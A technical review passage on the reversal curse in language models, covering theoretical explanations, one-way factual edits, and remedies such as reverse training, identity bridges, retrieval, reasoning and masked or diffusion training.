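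This model uses the same vector for a word whether it reads or predicts it. That doesn't connect the two directions, because $x^{\top}\Theta y$ and $y^{\top}\Theta x$ are equal for all words only if $\Theta$ is symmetric, and training doesn't make it symmetric. Random vectors with many components are nearly at right angles. With 1,000 components, two words typically have an overlap of about 0.03. The reverse gradient product contains two such overlaps, so it is about 0.001, compared with about 1 in the forward direction.

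The training data contain many pairs in both orders and one pair in forward order only. The researchers ask whether the model learns the missing order. They prove that, with high probability, at every time $t$ in training,

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}(t)}{\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}(0)} \;\geq\; \left(\frac{\mathcal{L}(t)}{\mathcal{L}(0)}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, $\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}$ is the loss on the missing order, and $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes if the vectors have enough components. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and the training loss has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value. The reverse loss is then still at least 93 percent of where it began. The proof requires very long vectors, though in experiments a length on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size was enough.

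The second model is a one-layer transformer that reads three-token statements of the form "A → B" or "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse, such as "parent of" and "child of". Again, many pairs appear in both orders and the rest in only one. Zhu and colleagues assume that each entity is a single token, that the weights start at zero, and that the last token does not attend to itself. Under these assumptions, the transformer reduces to a table, and its answer to "B ←" depends only on row B. As training continues, the probability of the correct forward answer approaches 1, but the probability of the correct reverse answer never exceeds that of a random guess, which is one divided by the vocabulary size.

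They call the cause weight asymmetry, meaning that training raises the weight from A to B without raising the weight from B to A. Their proof concerns a single trained matrix, and *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* extends the result to a product of two matrices. The same reasoning also predicts that training on "A → B" and "B → C" in separate statements doesn't teach the one-layer model to go straight from A to C, because nothing raises the weight from A to C.

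The assumptions limit what the proof can explain. The model attends only to the entity, so the arrow has no effect on its answer, and the model can't learn that one arrow undoes the other. It could still answer every reverse query if its table became symmetric, but the loss does not favor a symmetric table. A symmetric table would also be a poor fit for ordinary text, where "York" follows "New" much more often than "New" follows "York". Zhu and colleagues give the example of a symmetric loss that would turn "John is tall" into "tall is John".

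To see whether deeper networks behave the same way, the researchers trained 24-layer models with the GPT-2 design on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. Over ten random seeds, the models learned the training statements almost perfectly but predicted the missing reversed statements no better than a uniform guess. Given one entity, a model gave its partner a large score in the directions it had trained on and a score close to zero in the others.

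The one-layer model also has the asymmetry, so the asymmetry does not require several layers. Separate layers may add to the problem in large models, but removing the separation alone would not solve it. The experiment with more layers is less informative about learning a general rule, because 140 reversible pairs may be too few to learn one from.

### What key-value memories suggest

If trained transformers resemble the table, their weights should contain one-way entries. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, looked at the MLP layers, also known as feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Leaving out some constants, one of these layers computes

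$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

Each row of $K$ is a key and each row of $V$ is a value. The layer compares its input $x$ with every key, and the function $f$ sets negative matches to zero. The output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matched.

The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and found the 25 sentence beginnings that most activated each key. Graduate students recognized at least one pattern in every key's examples. One key, for example, was activated by text that ended partway through a range of times. The researchers also worked out which next token scored highest for each value. In the upper layers, this token matched the word that followed the key's top example up to 3.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.0004 percent for a random token. In the ten lowest layers, they almost never matched.

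A key of this kind activates on text the model has already read, and its value promotes what comes next. An entry that activates on "Valentina Tereshkova" and promotes a description of her doesn't help when the prompt contains the description and the answer is her name. The difference between lower and upper layers also fits the layer account, though Geva and colleagues suggest that lower layers may simply represent words in a different way.

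The layers only loosely resemble a neat table. Even 3.5 percent is a small share, and a typical input activates hundreds of memories in a layer. In at least 68 percent of examples, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory. The study also did not compare facts in two orders. The key-value description is still used, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). It makes one-way storage plausible but does not prove that models store facts that way.

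In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced how a model retrieves individual facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and reran each one with noise added to the name, which made the right answer less likely. Then they kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time to its original value, to see which states brought the answer back.

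The noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring an MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring an attention output recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about an entity as the model finishes reading its name. Their prompts started from the source, so the results don't show where a model would look up the answer to a reverse query.

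### Edits that work in one direction

Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts by writing to one of these layers. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), computes a key $k_*$ for the source and a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce a new target. It then changes the layer's output matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

The vector $\Lambda$ is proportional to the correction to the output, and $C$ describes how keys vary across ordinary text, which is used to minimize the edit's interference with other facts. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k$, which is close to zero unless $k$ resembles $k_*$. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris therefore takes effect when a prompt mentions the Space Needle, but not when it mentions only Paris, because that produces a different key.

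Berglund and colleagues cite the one-way effect of ROME edits as circumstantial evidence for the reversal curse. The effect is weak evidence about how models store facts during ordinary training, because ROME is designed to write a one-way entry. But it does suggest that the rest of the network can't derive the reverse fact from that entry.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, tested nine editing methods on a benchmark called BAKE (Bidirectional Assessment for Knowledge Editing). Its edits are deliberately false. For example, one edit makes Paris the capital of England. The reverse question then asks for the capital of England, and "Paris" counts as correct. The benchmark includes only cases where the unedited model gave the original answer, here "London". The table shows results for five of the methods on LLaMA-3 8B.

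| Method | How it makes the edit | Forward | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | Fine-tunes the weights | 96.4% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| ROME | Writes a key and a value | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit | Changes selected weights | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE | Adds a separate memory | 98.6% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
| IKE | Puts the fact in the prompt | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

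ROME's design can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning does not construct a key and a value as ROME does, yet it failed just as badly in reverse. The yes-or-no scores look better, but a question such as "Is the capital of England Paris?" mentions both places, so the model can start from Paris and recall England, as it could when it chose from a list of names.

Accuracy could miss some of what an edited model learned in reverse, because the new answer may have become more likely while remaining less likely than the old one. Xu and colleagues checked the log-probabilities in LLaMA-3 and found that, for most methods, the probability of the new reverse answer stayed the same or fell, and the probability of the old one barely changed. In most cases, the edit does not seem to have carried over to the reverse direction.

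IKE, which doesn't change the weights, did far better, as expected from the difference between in-context and in-weights information. It was still right only about half the time, whereas GPT-3 almost always reversed an invented fact in its prompt correctly. Most of IKE's errors were old answers, so reversing a statement in the prompt may be harder when it contradicts what the model learned in training.

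One-way edits can also occur in models that don't train from left to right. Diffusion language models learn by masked prediction, but a reverse query can still fail to activate an edit fitted to only one key, according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*. The paper's remedy is to install keys from both sides of the statement. Editing results therefore support the claim that an entry for one direction doesn't work for the other more strongly than the claim that left-to-right training is the cause.

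### Why doesn't a large model learn that facts are reversible?

These accounts explain why a model trained on one sentence doesn't learn the same fact in reverse, but not why a model trained on an enormous body of text doesn't learn that facts can usually be reversed. Berglund and colleagues argue that because people often state a fact both ways, a good meta-learner (a model that has learned how to learn from its data) would raise the probability of "B is A" after training on "A is B". They acknowledge that a myopic gradient does not rule out such a model.

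A small transformer can learn to infer a fact from its reverse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained 27 left-to-right models, each with about 206 million parameters, on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, the text included all eight relations, such as husband, daughter and father. For the other half, it left out the father and mother relations but included son and daughter. The models could fill in the missing facts only by learning from the complete families how the relations reverse.

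All 27 models memorized the training facts perfectly. Their results on the missing facts depended on weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training and so discourages a model from storing more than it needs. With weight decay below 1, the models did poorly. At higher settings, models with some random seeds still did poorly, but others answered almost every question correctly. A setting of 0.1, common for large language models, was too weak.

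Weight decay would not help in the four-word table, because it shrinks each row separately. It could help in a deeper network, where many facts share the same weights and one general structure may incur a smaller penalty than thousands of separate entries. When an edit gave a woman a new husband, the successful models usually updated his wife and the children's father to match, while the unsuccessful models almost never did. So left-to-right transformers can avoid both the reversal curse and one-way editing.

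However, the task was easier than recalling a celebrity from a description. Family members share a surname, so a model could be right a third of the time using only the surname and the relation. The people also appeared in several facts, sometimes as the source and sometimes as the target, so training included producing their names. Nobody knows whether large models trained on ordinary text form a similar structure, and Kim and colleagues leave the question open.

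Large models may fail to learn the pattern because they can often predict text without it. Berglund and colleagues point out that both orders of a fact frequently appear in the same document. A model can then predict the second statement by reading the first, which lowers its loss without changing how it stores the fact. This would give it plenty of practice at reversing statements in its prompt, which models do well, but little training pressure to store facts in a reversible form. No experiment described here tests this explanation. A test could train models on text in which the two orders always appear in separate documents.

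The myopic gradient can't be a complete answer either. In the experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, ordinary gradient descent changed how much a model learned from later documents, depending on whether they had a reliable tag. Training can therefore shape how a model learns, even though each update responds only to the current text. It remains unexplained why this happens for a tag but apparently not for the order of a fact.

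The accounts also treat A and B as interchangeable, so they predict the same pattern whether a name or a description comes first. They therefore can't explain the thinking bias that Lin and colleagues found, which is a tendency for models to start from a person's name.

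## What lets a left-to-right model recall a fact in reverse?

If training on "A is B" teaches a model only to predict B from A, the obvious remedy is to train it to predict A from B as well. This can raise reverse accuracy from zero to nearly 100 percent, but a model trained in both directions has not inferred one from the other. Fewer remedies leave the missing direction out of the training data. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, finds that all the remedies that change the training data aim to expose the model to both directions.

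The remedies below keep next-token prediction. In the experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues, reverse recall depended on predicting the source, so for each remedy one can ask whether training makes the model predict the source and, if so, what the model predicts it from.

### Training on reversed text

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every training text and a reversed copy of it. The model still predicts from left to right, but in the reversed copy the end of the text comes first. They compared four ways of reversing, shown here for "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

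| Method | What changes places | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token reversal | Single tokens | Like word reversal, but the pieces of long words swap places too |
| Word reversal | Single words | Pfeiffer Lee Mary of son the is Cruise Tom |
| Entity-preserving reversal | Words, except that names stay whole | Mary Lee Pfeiffer of son the is Tom Cruise |
| Random segment reversal | Chunks of random length | Pfeiffer / of Mary Lee / the son / Tom Cruise is |

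The slashes stand for a special token that marks the end of a chunk. The chunks differ each time the text comes up in training.

None of the results is normal English, so the model has to apply what it learns from them to ordinary questions. Golovneva and colleagues tested this with pairs of entities named by made-up code words. Every pair appeared in the training data as "A has a feature B", and half of the pairs also appeared as "B is a feature of A". They then tested the model on the reversed statements for the other half.

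| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random segments of up to three words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Random segments of up to five words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Word reversal fails on long names because it trains the model to produce them backward. It also failed this way on the 100,000 invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li had used. Given all six details about a person, models trained with entity-preserving reversal produced the full name 99.0 percent of the time, while those trained with word reversal never did. When the question asked only for the last name, entity-preserving reversal scored 0.3 percent and word reversal 99.3 percent. Word reversal puts the last name first, so the model can produce it directly. A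 model that has learned whole names apparently has to produce the first name before it can produce the last.

No method scored above 0.2 percent when the question gave only a date of birth. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other details, and Golovneva and colleagues think the model ties the name to all of them jointly. Reverse training thus seems to teach the predictions that the reversed text contains rather than a general ability to look facts up backward.

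For the invented celebrities, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, with these results.

| Fine-tuning | Name first: forward | Name first: reverse | Description first: forward | Description first: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.3% | 0.0% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 79.0% | 89.7% | 99.7% | 6.0% |
| Random segments of up to 25 tokens | 78.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 70.0% |

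In the last column, the model has to produce a description from a name. Entity-preserving reversal barely helps because it keeps names whole but scrambles descriptions. Random segments are sometimes long enough to keep a whole description in its normal order.

Reversal doubles the amount of text to train on. To measure how this affects general performance, Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters. One group of models trained on a trillion tokens in both normal and reversed form, while a comparison model used the same computing power to train on two trillion tokens of ordinary text. On nine standard benchmarks, random segment reversal averaged 48.8 percent and the comparison model 49.4 percent. A model trained on only the first trillion tokens, without reversal, averaged 47.5 percent. Reversal therefore helps slightly when text is limited, but if more ordinary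 text is available, training on that instead gives slightly better results for the same computing power.

The benefit for real facts was modest at this scale. Given the name of a celebrity's parent, the best reverse-trained model named the celebrity in at least one of ten tries for 10.4 percent of questions, while the comparison model did so for 3.9 percent. The reverse-trained model used entity-preserving reversal for only 5 percent of its reversed text and word reversal for the rest, because finding all the names in a trillion tokens takes a lot of computation.

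### Training on the model's own inferences

A program can reverse text mechanically without understanding it. A language model can instead write the reversed statements itself, since it reverses facts well when they are in its prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) first compared in-context learning with finetuning on the same data, then combined them.

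The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 3,600 training examples about the invented celebrities. Some people appeared only with the name first, and others appeared in both orders in separate examples. The model either trained on the examples or received all of them in its prompt. For each person in the name-first group, they gave the model the description and compared the probabilities it assigned to four names, one of them correct. The names were not listed with the description, so the model could not start from each name and recall forward, as it could in the multiple-choice tests.

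When the prompt contained all the information, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because it always preferred names it had learned to produce in training. This supports the earlier explanation of why GPT-3 did worse than chance on the same kind of question.

Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having a language model write out what follows from the training data and adding the results to the training set. In local prompts, they gave the model one sentence and asked for rephrasings and inferences. In global prompts, they gave it the whole dataset and asked for the consequences of one document. Fine-tuning on the expanded set brought accuracy on reversed facts close to the level the model reached when all the facts were in its prompt.

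However, the model made these inferences while reading, before the training that stored them. In that training, the reversed statements were ordinary examples of predicting the source from the target. The researchers also told the model what sort of inference to make, by including worked reversals in the local prompt, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips".

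Another experiment used nonsense words for a hierarchy of animals and objects, so "dogs are a type of mammal" became "gruds are a type of abmes". Plain fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could also infer the answer from other facts in the data. If eagles have wings and birds have wings, a model may connect eagles with birds without reversing anything. A correct answer to a reversed question is therefore weak evidence of reversal unless the researcher has ruled out such inferences.

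The nonsense hierarchy also bears on the suggestion that large models have little need to store facts reversibly because both orders often appear in the same document. Lampinen and colleagues found that added inferences helped more when they split each document into sentences and trained on each one separately. They similarly suggest that a model learns less from a statement when the preceding text already makes it likely. The experiment tested how well a model learns the statements it sees, so it does not show whether splitting would teach a general rule of reversal.

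Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested whether the added inferences teach such a rule. They taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two separate hierarchies of nonsense words but added inferences for only one. On that hierarchy, the additions improved reverse recall, probably because they included the test questions. On the other hierarchy, the model did no better than after plain fine-tuning, so it had learned the reversed facts it saw in training but nothing it could apply there.

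### Linking an entity to itself

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* proposes adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. Each of these sentences, called an identity bridge, links an entity to itself. It contains no information about who is married to whom, but it can change which solution the model learns.

The argument concerns a one-layer transformer that reads an entity and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and predicts another entity. The scores come from a matrix $W$, the product of two trained matrices. If A stands for the wives and B for the husbands, $W$ has four blocks:

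$$W = \begin{pmatrix} W_{A \to A} & W_{B \to A} \\ W_{A \to B} & W_{B \to B} \end{pmatrix}$$

The forward facts belong in the lower left block, and reverse recall needs the upper right one. Many matrices fit the training data equally well. Under the paper's assumptions, gradient descent tends toward the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Roughly, a matrix has a small nuclear norm if its entries are small and its rows repeat one another.

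The first theorem says that with forward facts alone, the upper right block holds nothing that favors one wife over another. Given a husband $b$ whose wife is $a$, the model satisfies

$$\text{score}(a \mid b) - \text{score}(a' \mid b) = 0$$

for every other wife $a'$. The second theorem says that after training on identity examples as well, this difference is greater than zero, for wrong answers of either kind.

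A matrix with one number per block shows why. Let $y$ be the unknown reverse entry, and suppose that fitting a training example requires an entry of 1. The two cases are then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & y \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & y \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With forward data only, on the left, the nuclear norm is $1 + |y|$, so the minimum-norm solution has $y = 0$. With the identity examples, on the right, the norm is about 2.24 at $y = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 at $y = 1$. Filling in the reverse entry lowers the norm because it makes the two rows identical. This small case leaves out the relation and the competition between names, but the full solution has the same pattern.

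The theorems assume that the vector for "wife" is exactly the negative of the vector for "husband". A pretrained model might represent opposite relations in roughly this way, but the one-layer model doesn't have to learn to do so. The result therefore concerns storing a fact reversibly once a model already represents the relations as inverses.

In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, plain identity sentences did not work. The model never learned the reverse facts, and by the end it answered about 60 percent of questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" by repeating "Bob". The researchers had more success when they rewrote the identity sentence for Alice:

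- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times.
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice".
- "The name of Bob is Bob".

After training on such sentences for 100 randomly matched couples, the model answered about half of the reverse questions correctly, compared with the 1 percent expected from guessing among the 100 wives. The results for parents and children were similar.

The rewriting gives the model a way to infer the answer. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both have the name Bob, so the model may come to treat them alike. It has also learned that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, so it can infer that Bob's wife is Alice. Similarly, a model that learns that John lives in Japan and speaks Japanese can infer that Mike, who also lives in Japan, speaks Japanese.

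This is the best evidence among these remedies that a left-to-right model can derive a reverse fact in its weights. Training makes the model predict "Alice", but never from "Bob", and neither added sentence mentions both people. However, someone has to write a sentence for each wife explaining how "wife" is the inverse of "husband", so the model does not discover the rule on its own.

The effect is also fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100 percent when the "names" were single-token numbers, but about 10 percent for three-token names. It also varied with weight decay, rising from 12 percent at 0.15 to 55 percent at 0.30, then falling to 33 percent at 0.45. Weight decay encourages a small nuclear norm, which may also be why it helped the models trained on invented families.

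### Putting the document back in the prompt

A system can also look the fact up when someone asks, without changing its weights. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) relates this to 1920s experiments on rats. Rats that explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water there, but went straight to them when they later needed them. They had learned something of no use at the time, which psychologists call latent learning. The paper argues that language models mostly fail at this when they learn in their weights, and that the reversal curse is one example of the failure.

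In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 entities. The training data stated 20,000 relations in forward order and 19,800 of them in reverse as well, and the test asked for the remaining 200 reversals. The models recalled the forward facts and could reverse a statement in the prompt, but they scored close to zero on the 200, so seeing the other facts in both orders had not taught them to recall the rest in reverse.

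For other models, the researchers used what they call oracle retrieval. They put a document containing the forward fact into the prompt for each question, along with some irrelevant documents. These models answered the 200 reverse questions very well. Neither irrelevant documents alone nor training on larger batches helped much, so the improvement came from having the right document in the prompt.

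The models had to learn how to use retrieved documents. In the main experiment, one in eight training sequences contained both a forward statement and its reverse, which let the models practice reversing what they had just read. Without those sequences, accuracy on the test fell to about 12 percent, even though the models had retrieved documents throughout training. Large pretrained models already have this skill, so they may not need the practice.

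"Oracle" means that the researchers chose the right document themselves. They point out that finding it is the hard part in practice. A keyword search can find a sentence about Valentina Tereshkova from either her name or her description, so word order should not be a major obstacle. But the search could miss the document if the question uses different words, or return too many other matches.

### Reasoning before the answer

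Reasoning also brings facts into the context, but the model has to retrieve them from its own weights. Chaudhry and colleagues tried to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this. After the model had learned facts about invented celebrities, they fine-tuned it on a few examples of useful reasoning by a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. They tested it on 30 people it had never had to name from a description.

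Plain fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question. The model trained to reason did better, and more attempts helped, but its accuracy on a single attempt stayed well below that of a model with all the facts in its prompt.

In one successful example, the model was asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken. It named more than a dozen people in turn, recalled what each was known for, and rejected those who did not fit. It also returned to two people it had already ruled out. It always recalled the description from the name, so it never reversed a fact. This is the method suggested earlier for finding Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

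The method works only if the model generates the right name, so the researchers also trained it to produce random names from the dataset without any description. Going through the candidates was feasible because there were only 120 names. It would be far harder with the 100,000 people in the biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that writing out intermediate steps did not help. Checking a candidate can also fail, because the model may recall incorrectly what the person did.

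Reinforcement learning might also have rewarded the test names when they came up in the reasoning for other questions. Chaudhry and colleagues used separate prompt prefixes to prevent this in their experiment with the two hierarchies, but not in the one with celebrities. Single-attempt accuracy was about the same in both, so this leakage is an unlikely explanation.

The benefit of reasoning carried over to the second hierarchy, on which the model had not been trained to reason, but the benefit of added inferences did not. Reasoning helped most when a chain of other facts led to the answer. When a question could be answered only by reversing a single fact, reasoning still worked better than added inferences but much less well than putting the data in the prompt.

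On real facts, reasoning almost closed GPT-5's gap between forward and reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues also tested facts that models had stored but could not recall in both directions without reasoning. In models trained specifically to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of these facts, compared with at most 20 percent of facts the models had not stored. It also made answers more consistent across repeated attempts, so the improvement did not come from more varied guesses. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models reach what they have stored. Guessing a name and checking it would produce the same pattern, since a model needs a stored forward fact to check its guess.

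Better checking might therefore make reasoning more useful. Gekhman and colleagues found that favoring chains of reasoning without false factual statements made the final answers more accurate. They did not test this on reversed facts in particular.

### Which remedies supply the reverse, and which derive it?

Whether a remedy supplies the missing direction depends on whether training includes predicting the tested source from its target.

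| Remedy | Does training include that prediction? | How the model gets the reverse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed text | Yes, in unusual word order | Supplied by reordering the text |
| The model's own inferences | Yes | Derived in a prompt, then supplied in training |
| Identity bridge | No | Derived in the weights |
| Retrieval | No | Derived from a document in the prompt |
| Reasoning | No | Derived by recalling facts forward and comparing them |

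If someone has supplied the reversed form of a fact in advance, the model can recall it without extra computation. Retrieval and reasoning can handle questions that nobody anticipated, but they require more computation for each answer. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems to need both approaches, since a search can fail and nobody can predict every question.

Of the remedies described here, only the identity bridge stores a reverse link in the model's weights when that link was absent from the training text. So far it has worked on sets of a hundred couples or parent-child pairs, with short names and relations whose inverses the model already knew. A natural next test would be the invented celebrities, whose long descriptions are much harder to treat as another name for the same person.

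## When a model can recall a fact both ways, has it stored one fact or two?

The remedies described so far keep ordinary next-token prediction and change the training text, the prompt or the reasoning. Another approach changes what the model is trained to predict. Models trained this way can often recall a fact in both directions even when the text states it in only one. They probably do so by learning two one-way associations from the same sentence, though the tests for a single shared association are still crude.

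### The factorization curse

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, give the most general account. By the chain rule of probability, there are two ways to write the probability of a pair of tokens:

$$p(A, B) = p(A)\,p(B \mid A) = p(B)\,p(A \mid B)$$

Left-to-right training uses only the first product, and nothing forces the network's other predictions to agree with it.

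Each way of splitting the probability is called a factorization. A model has the factorization curse if its predictions in some other order don't multiply to the same probability as its predictions in the training order. The reversal curse is one case of this problem. A text of $D$ tokens has $D!$ possible orders, which is 6 for three tokens and over 3.6 million for ten.

Masked prediction trains a model on more of the prediction orders. In the earlier four-word table, the single sentence "A B" updates both rows, because hiding B trains the model to predict B from A, and hiding A trains it to predict A from B.

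The masking rate matters, however. BERT, an early masked model, hides each token with 15 percent probability, so all five tokens of a five-token name are hidden together only about once in 13,000 times. The rest of the time, the model can use the visible parts of the name to guess any hidden ones, so it is rarely trained to produce the whole name from the description. Kitouni and colleagues instead draw a new masking rate between 0 and 1 for each text. Averaged over all rates, the whole name is hidden one time in six.

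They compared this varying-rate masking with left-to-right training on three tasks.

| Task | Left-to-right: forward | Left-to-right: reverse | Varying-rate masking: forward | Varying-rate masking: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of made-up code words | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Names and birth dates of 10,000 invented people | 100% | 0% | 100% | 68% |
| Facts from Wikipedia passages | 14% | 4.3% | 11% | 7.9% |

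A model with a fixed masking rate did about equally poorly in both directions on the code words, scoring 21 and 22 percent.

Training on reversed biographies failed when a question gave only a date of birth. Random masking sometimes leaves the date visible and hides most of the rest of the biography, so the model gets practice with the date alone. It learns to answer these questions, but slowly. Reverse accuracy was still rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100 percent.

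The Wikipedia results are much weaker. They come from models with only 100 million parameters, and masking improved reverse recall but somewhat reduced forward recall. Kitouni and colleagues think the masking objective is harder because the model must predict a word from a few scattered others instead of predicting the next one.

### Diffusion models and masked fine-tuning

Masked diffusion models also train with varying masking rates. To generate text, such a model starts with every position hidden and fills in the tokens over several steps, in any order. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one with 8 billion parameters, called LLaDA, on 2.3 trillion tokens. Its loss is

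$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log p(x^i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

where $t$ is the masking rate. Dividing by $t$ makes up for the smaller number of hidden tokens at low rates.

The researchers tested LLaDA on 496 pairs of neighboring lines from famous Chinese poems. It produced the next line 48.8 percent of the time and the previous line 42.4 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 82.7 and 34.3 percent, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 75.9 and 38.0 percent. LLaDA's gap between directions is small mainly because it is much worse at producing the next line. On previous lines, it leads GPT-4o by only about 8 points and Qwen2.5 by about 4. The three models also had different training data. As with *Pride and Prejudice*, the test measures recitation more than recall of facts.

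*Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) makes a more controlled comparison by fine-tuning LLaDA and several left-to-right models on the same new facts. It also tests whether the benefit requires a diffusion model. In its method, masked fine-tuning, the prompt contains a copy of the document with some tokens hidden, and the model writes out the complete document from left to right. This is still next-token prediction, but when the model has to write a name that is hidden in the copy, it can already see the description that comes later in the document.

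The table shows scores on reverse questions. The Llama model has 8 billion parameters, like LLaDA.

| Training | Name-first celebrities | Description-first celebrities | Invented biographies | Wikipedia articles on 2025 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard, with paraphrases | 0.4% | 7.1% | 0.1% | 39.6% |
| LLaDA, no paraphrases | 91.3% | 79.0% | 69.6% | 77.8% |
| Llama, masked fine-tuning, no paraphrases | 94.9% | 92.3% | 59.8% | 93.0% |

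The scores are somewhat inflated because they measure the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response, and because they come from the best checkpoint in each run. But the difference between the two Llama rows is far too large for scoring to explain. A left-to-right model can gain nearly all of the diffusion model's advantage, so the advantage seems to come from the prediction task, not from how diffusion models generate text.

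He, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *DiffER* that diffusion models have the reversal curse too. They trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", with random masking, and then fine-tuned it to answer "A's parent is whom?" It answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.0 percent of the time, but its scores on the reverse questions were only 24.9 percent for "Whose parent is B?" and 46.7 percent for "Who is B's child?" The researchers attribute the curse to the model breaking up names that span several tokens, data that state the relation in one direction, and too little training on inverse relations.

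But word order can't explain most of this drop. The model scored only 24.5 percent on "Whose child is A?", even though A is in the question and B is the answer, as in training. He and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with three other question forms. In three of the four cases, the model did better on a question in the opposite direction with similar phrasing than on one in the trained direction with different phrasing. Fine-tuning also masked only the answers, so the model practiced only one direction. The result shows that masking doesn't guarantee flexible recall, but it is weaker evidence for a reversal curse like that of left-to-right models, whose reverse scores are usually close to zero.

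### Why masking in one order helps in the other

Jeon and colleagues point out a gap in the usual explanation of why masking works. When training hides A in "A is B", the model learns to complete "? is B", whereas the reverse query is "B is ?". Both require the model to predict A from B, but the blank is on a different side of B in each, and the training objective doesn't guarantee that learning one will help with the other.

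They study a one-layer masked diffusion model. If the blank is at position $i$ and B is at position $j$, B adds this amount to the score of A as the missing word:

$$\alpha_{i,j}\; Y_{A,B}$$

The number $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly B supports A as an answer, regardless of B's position. The weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the share of the blank's attention that goes to B. Jeon and colleagues prove that training on "? is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$. Because "B is ?" uses the same number, this training also helps the model answer that query, provided the blank still attends to B when B comes first. They also prove that, under certain statistical assumptions, the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated.

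The argument depends on how the model represents positions. Relative encodings such as RoPE and ALiBi change only the attention scores, based on the distance between two tokens. Absolute encodings add the position to the token's own vector, so the support that B gives to A varies with B's position. To test this, the researchers trained one-layer models on ten-token sequences that contained each pair in only one order. They tested the models only on recalling the first member of a pair when given the second.

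| Position encoding | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |

In these results, the encodings rank in the order the theory predicts. A one-layer left-to-right model scored 99.8 percent in the trained direction and zero in reverse. In LLaDA itself, fine-tuning on one order steadily raised the probability of the right answer in the other order, though it stayed lower than in the trained order.

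The number that Jeon and colleagues describe as shared storage, $Y_{A,B}$, is shared between two *word orders*, and in both of them the model predicts A given B. The support that A gives to B is a different number, $Y_{B,A}$, which training raises when B is masked. In this account, a model that can go from A to B and from B to A still has two entries, as the four-word table would, and masking fills in both from one sentence.

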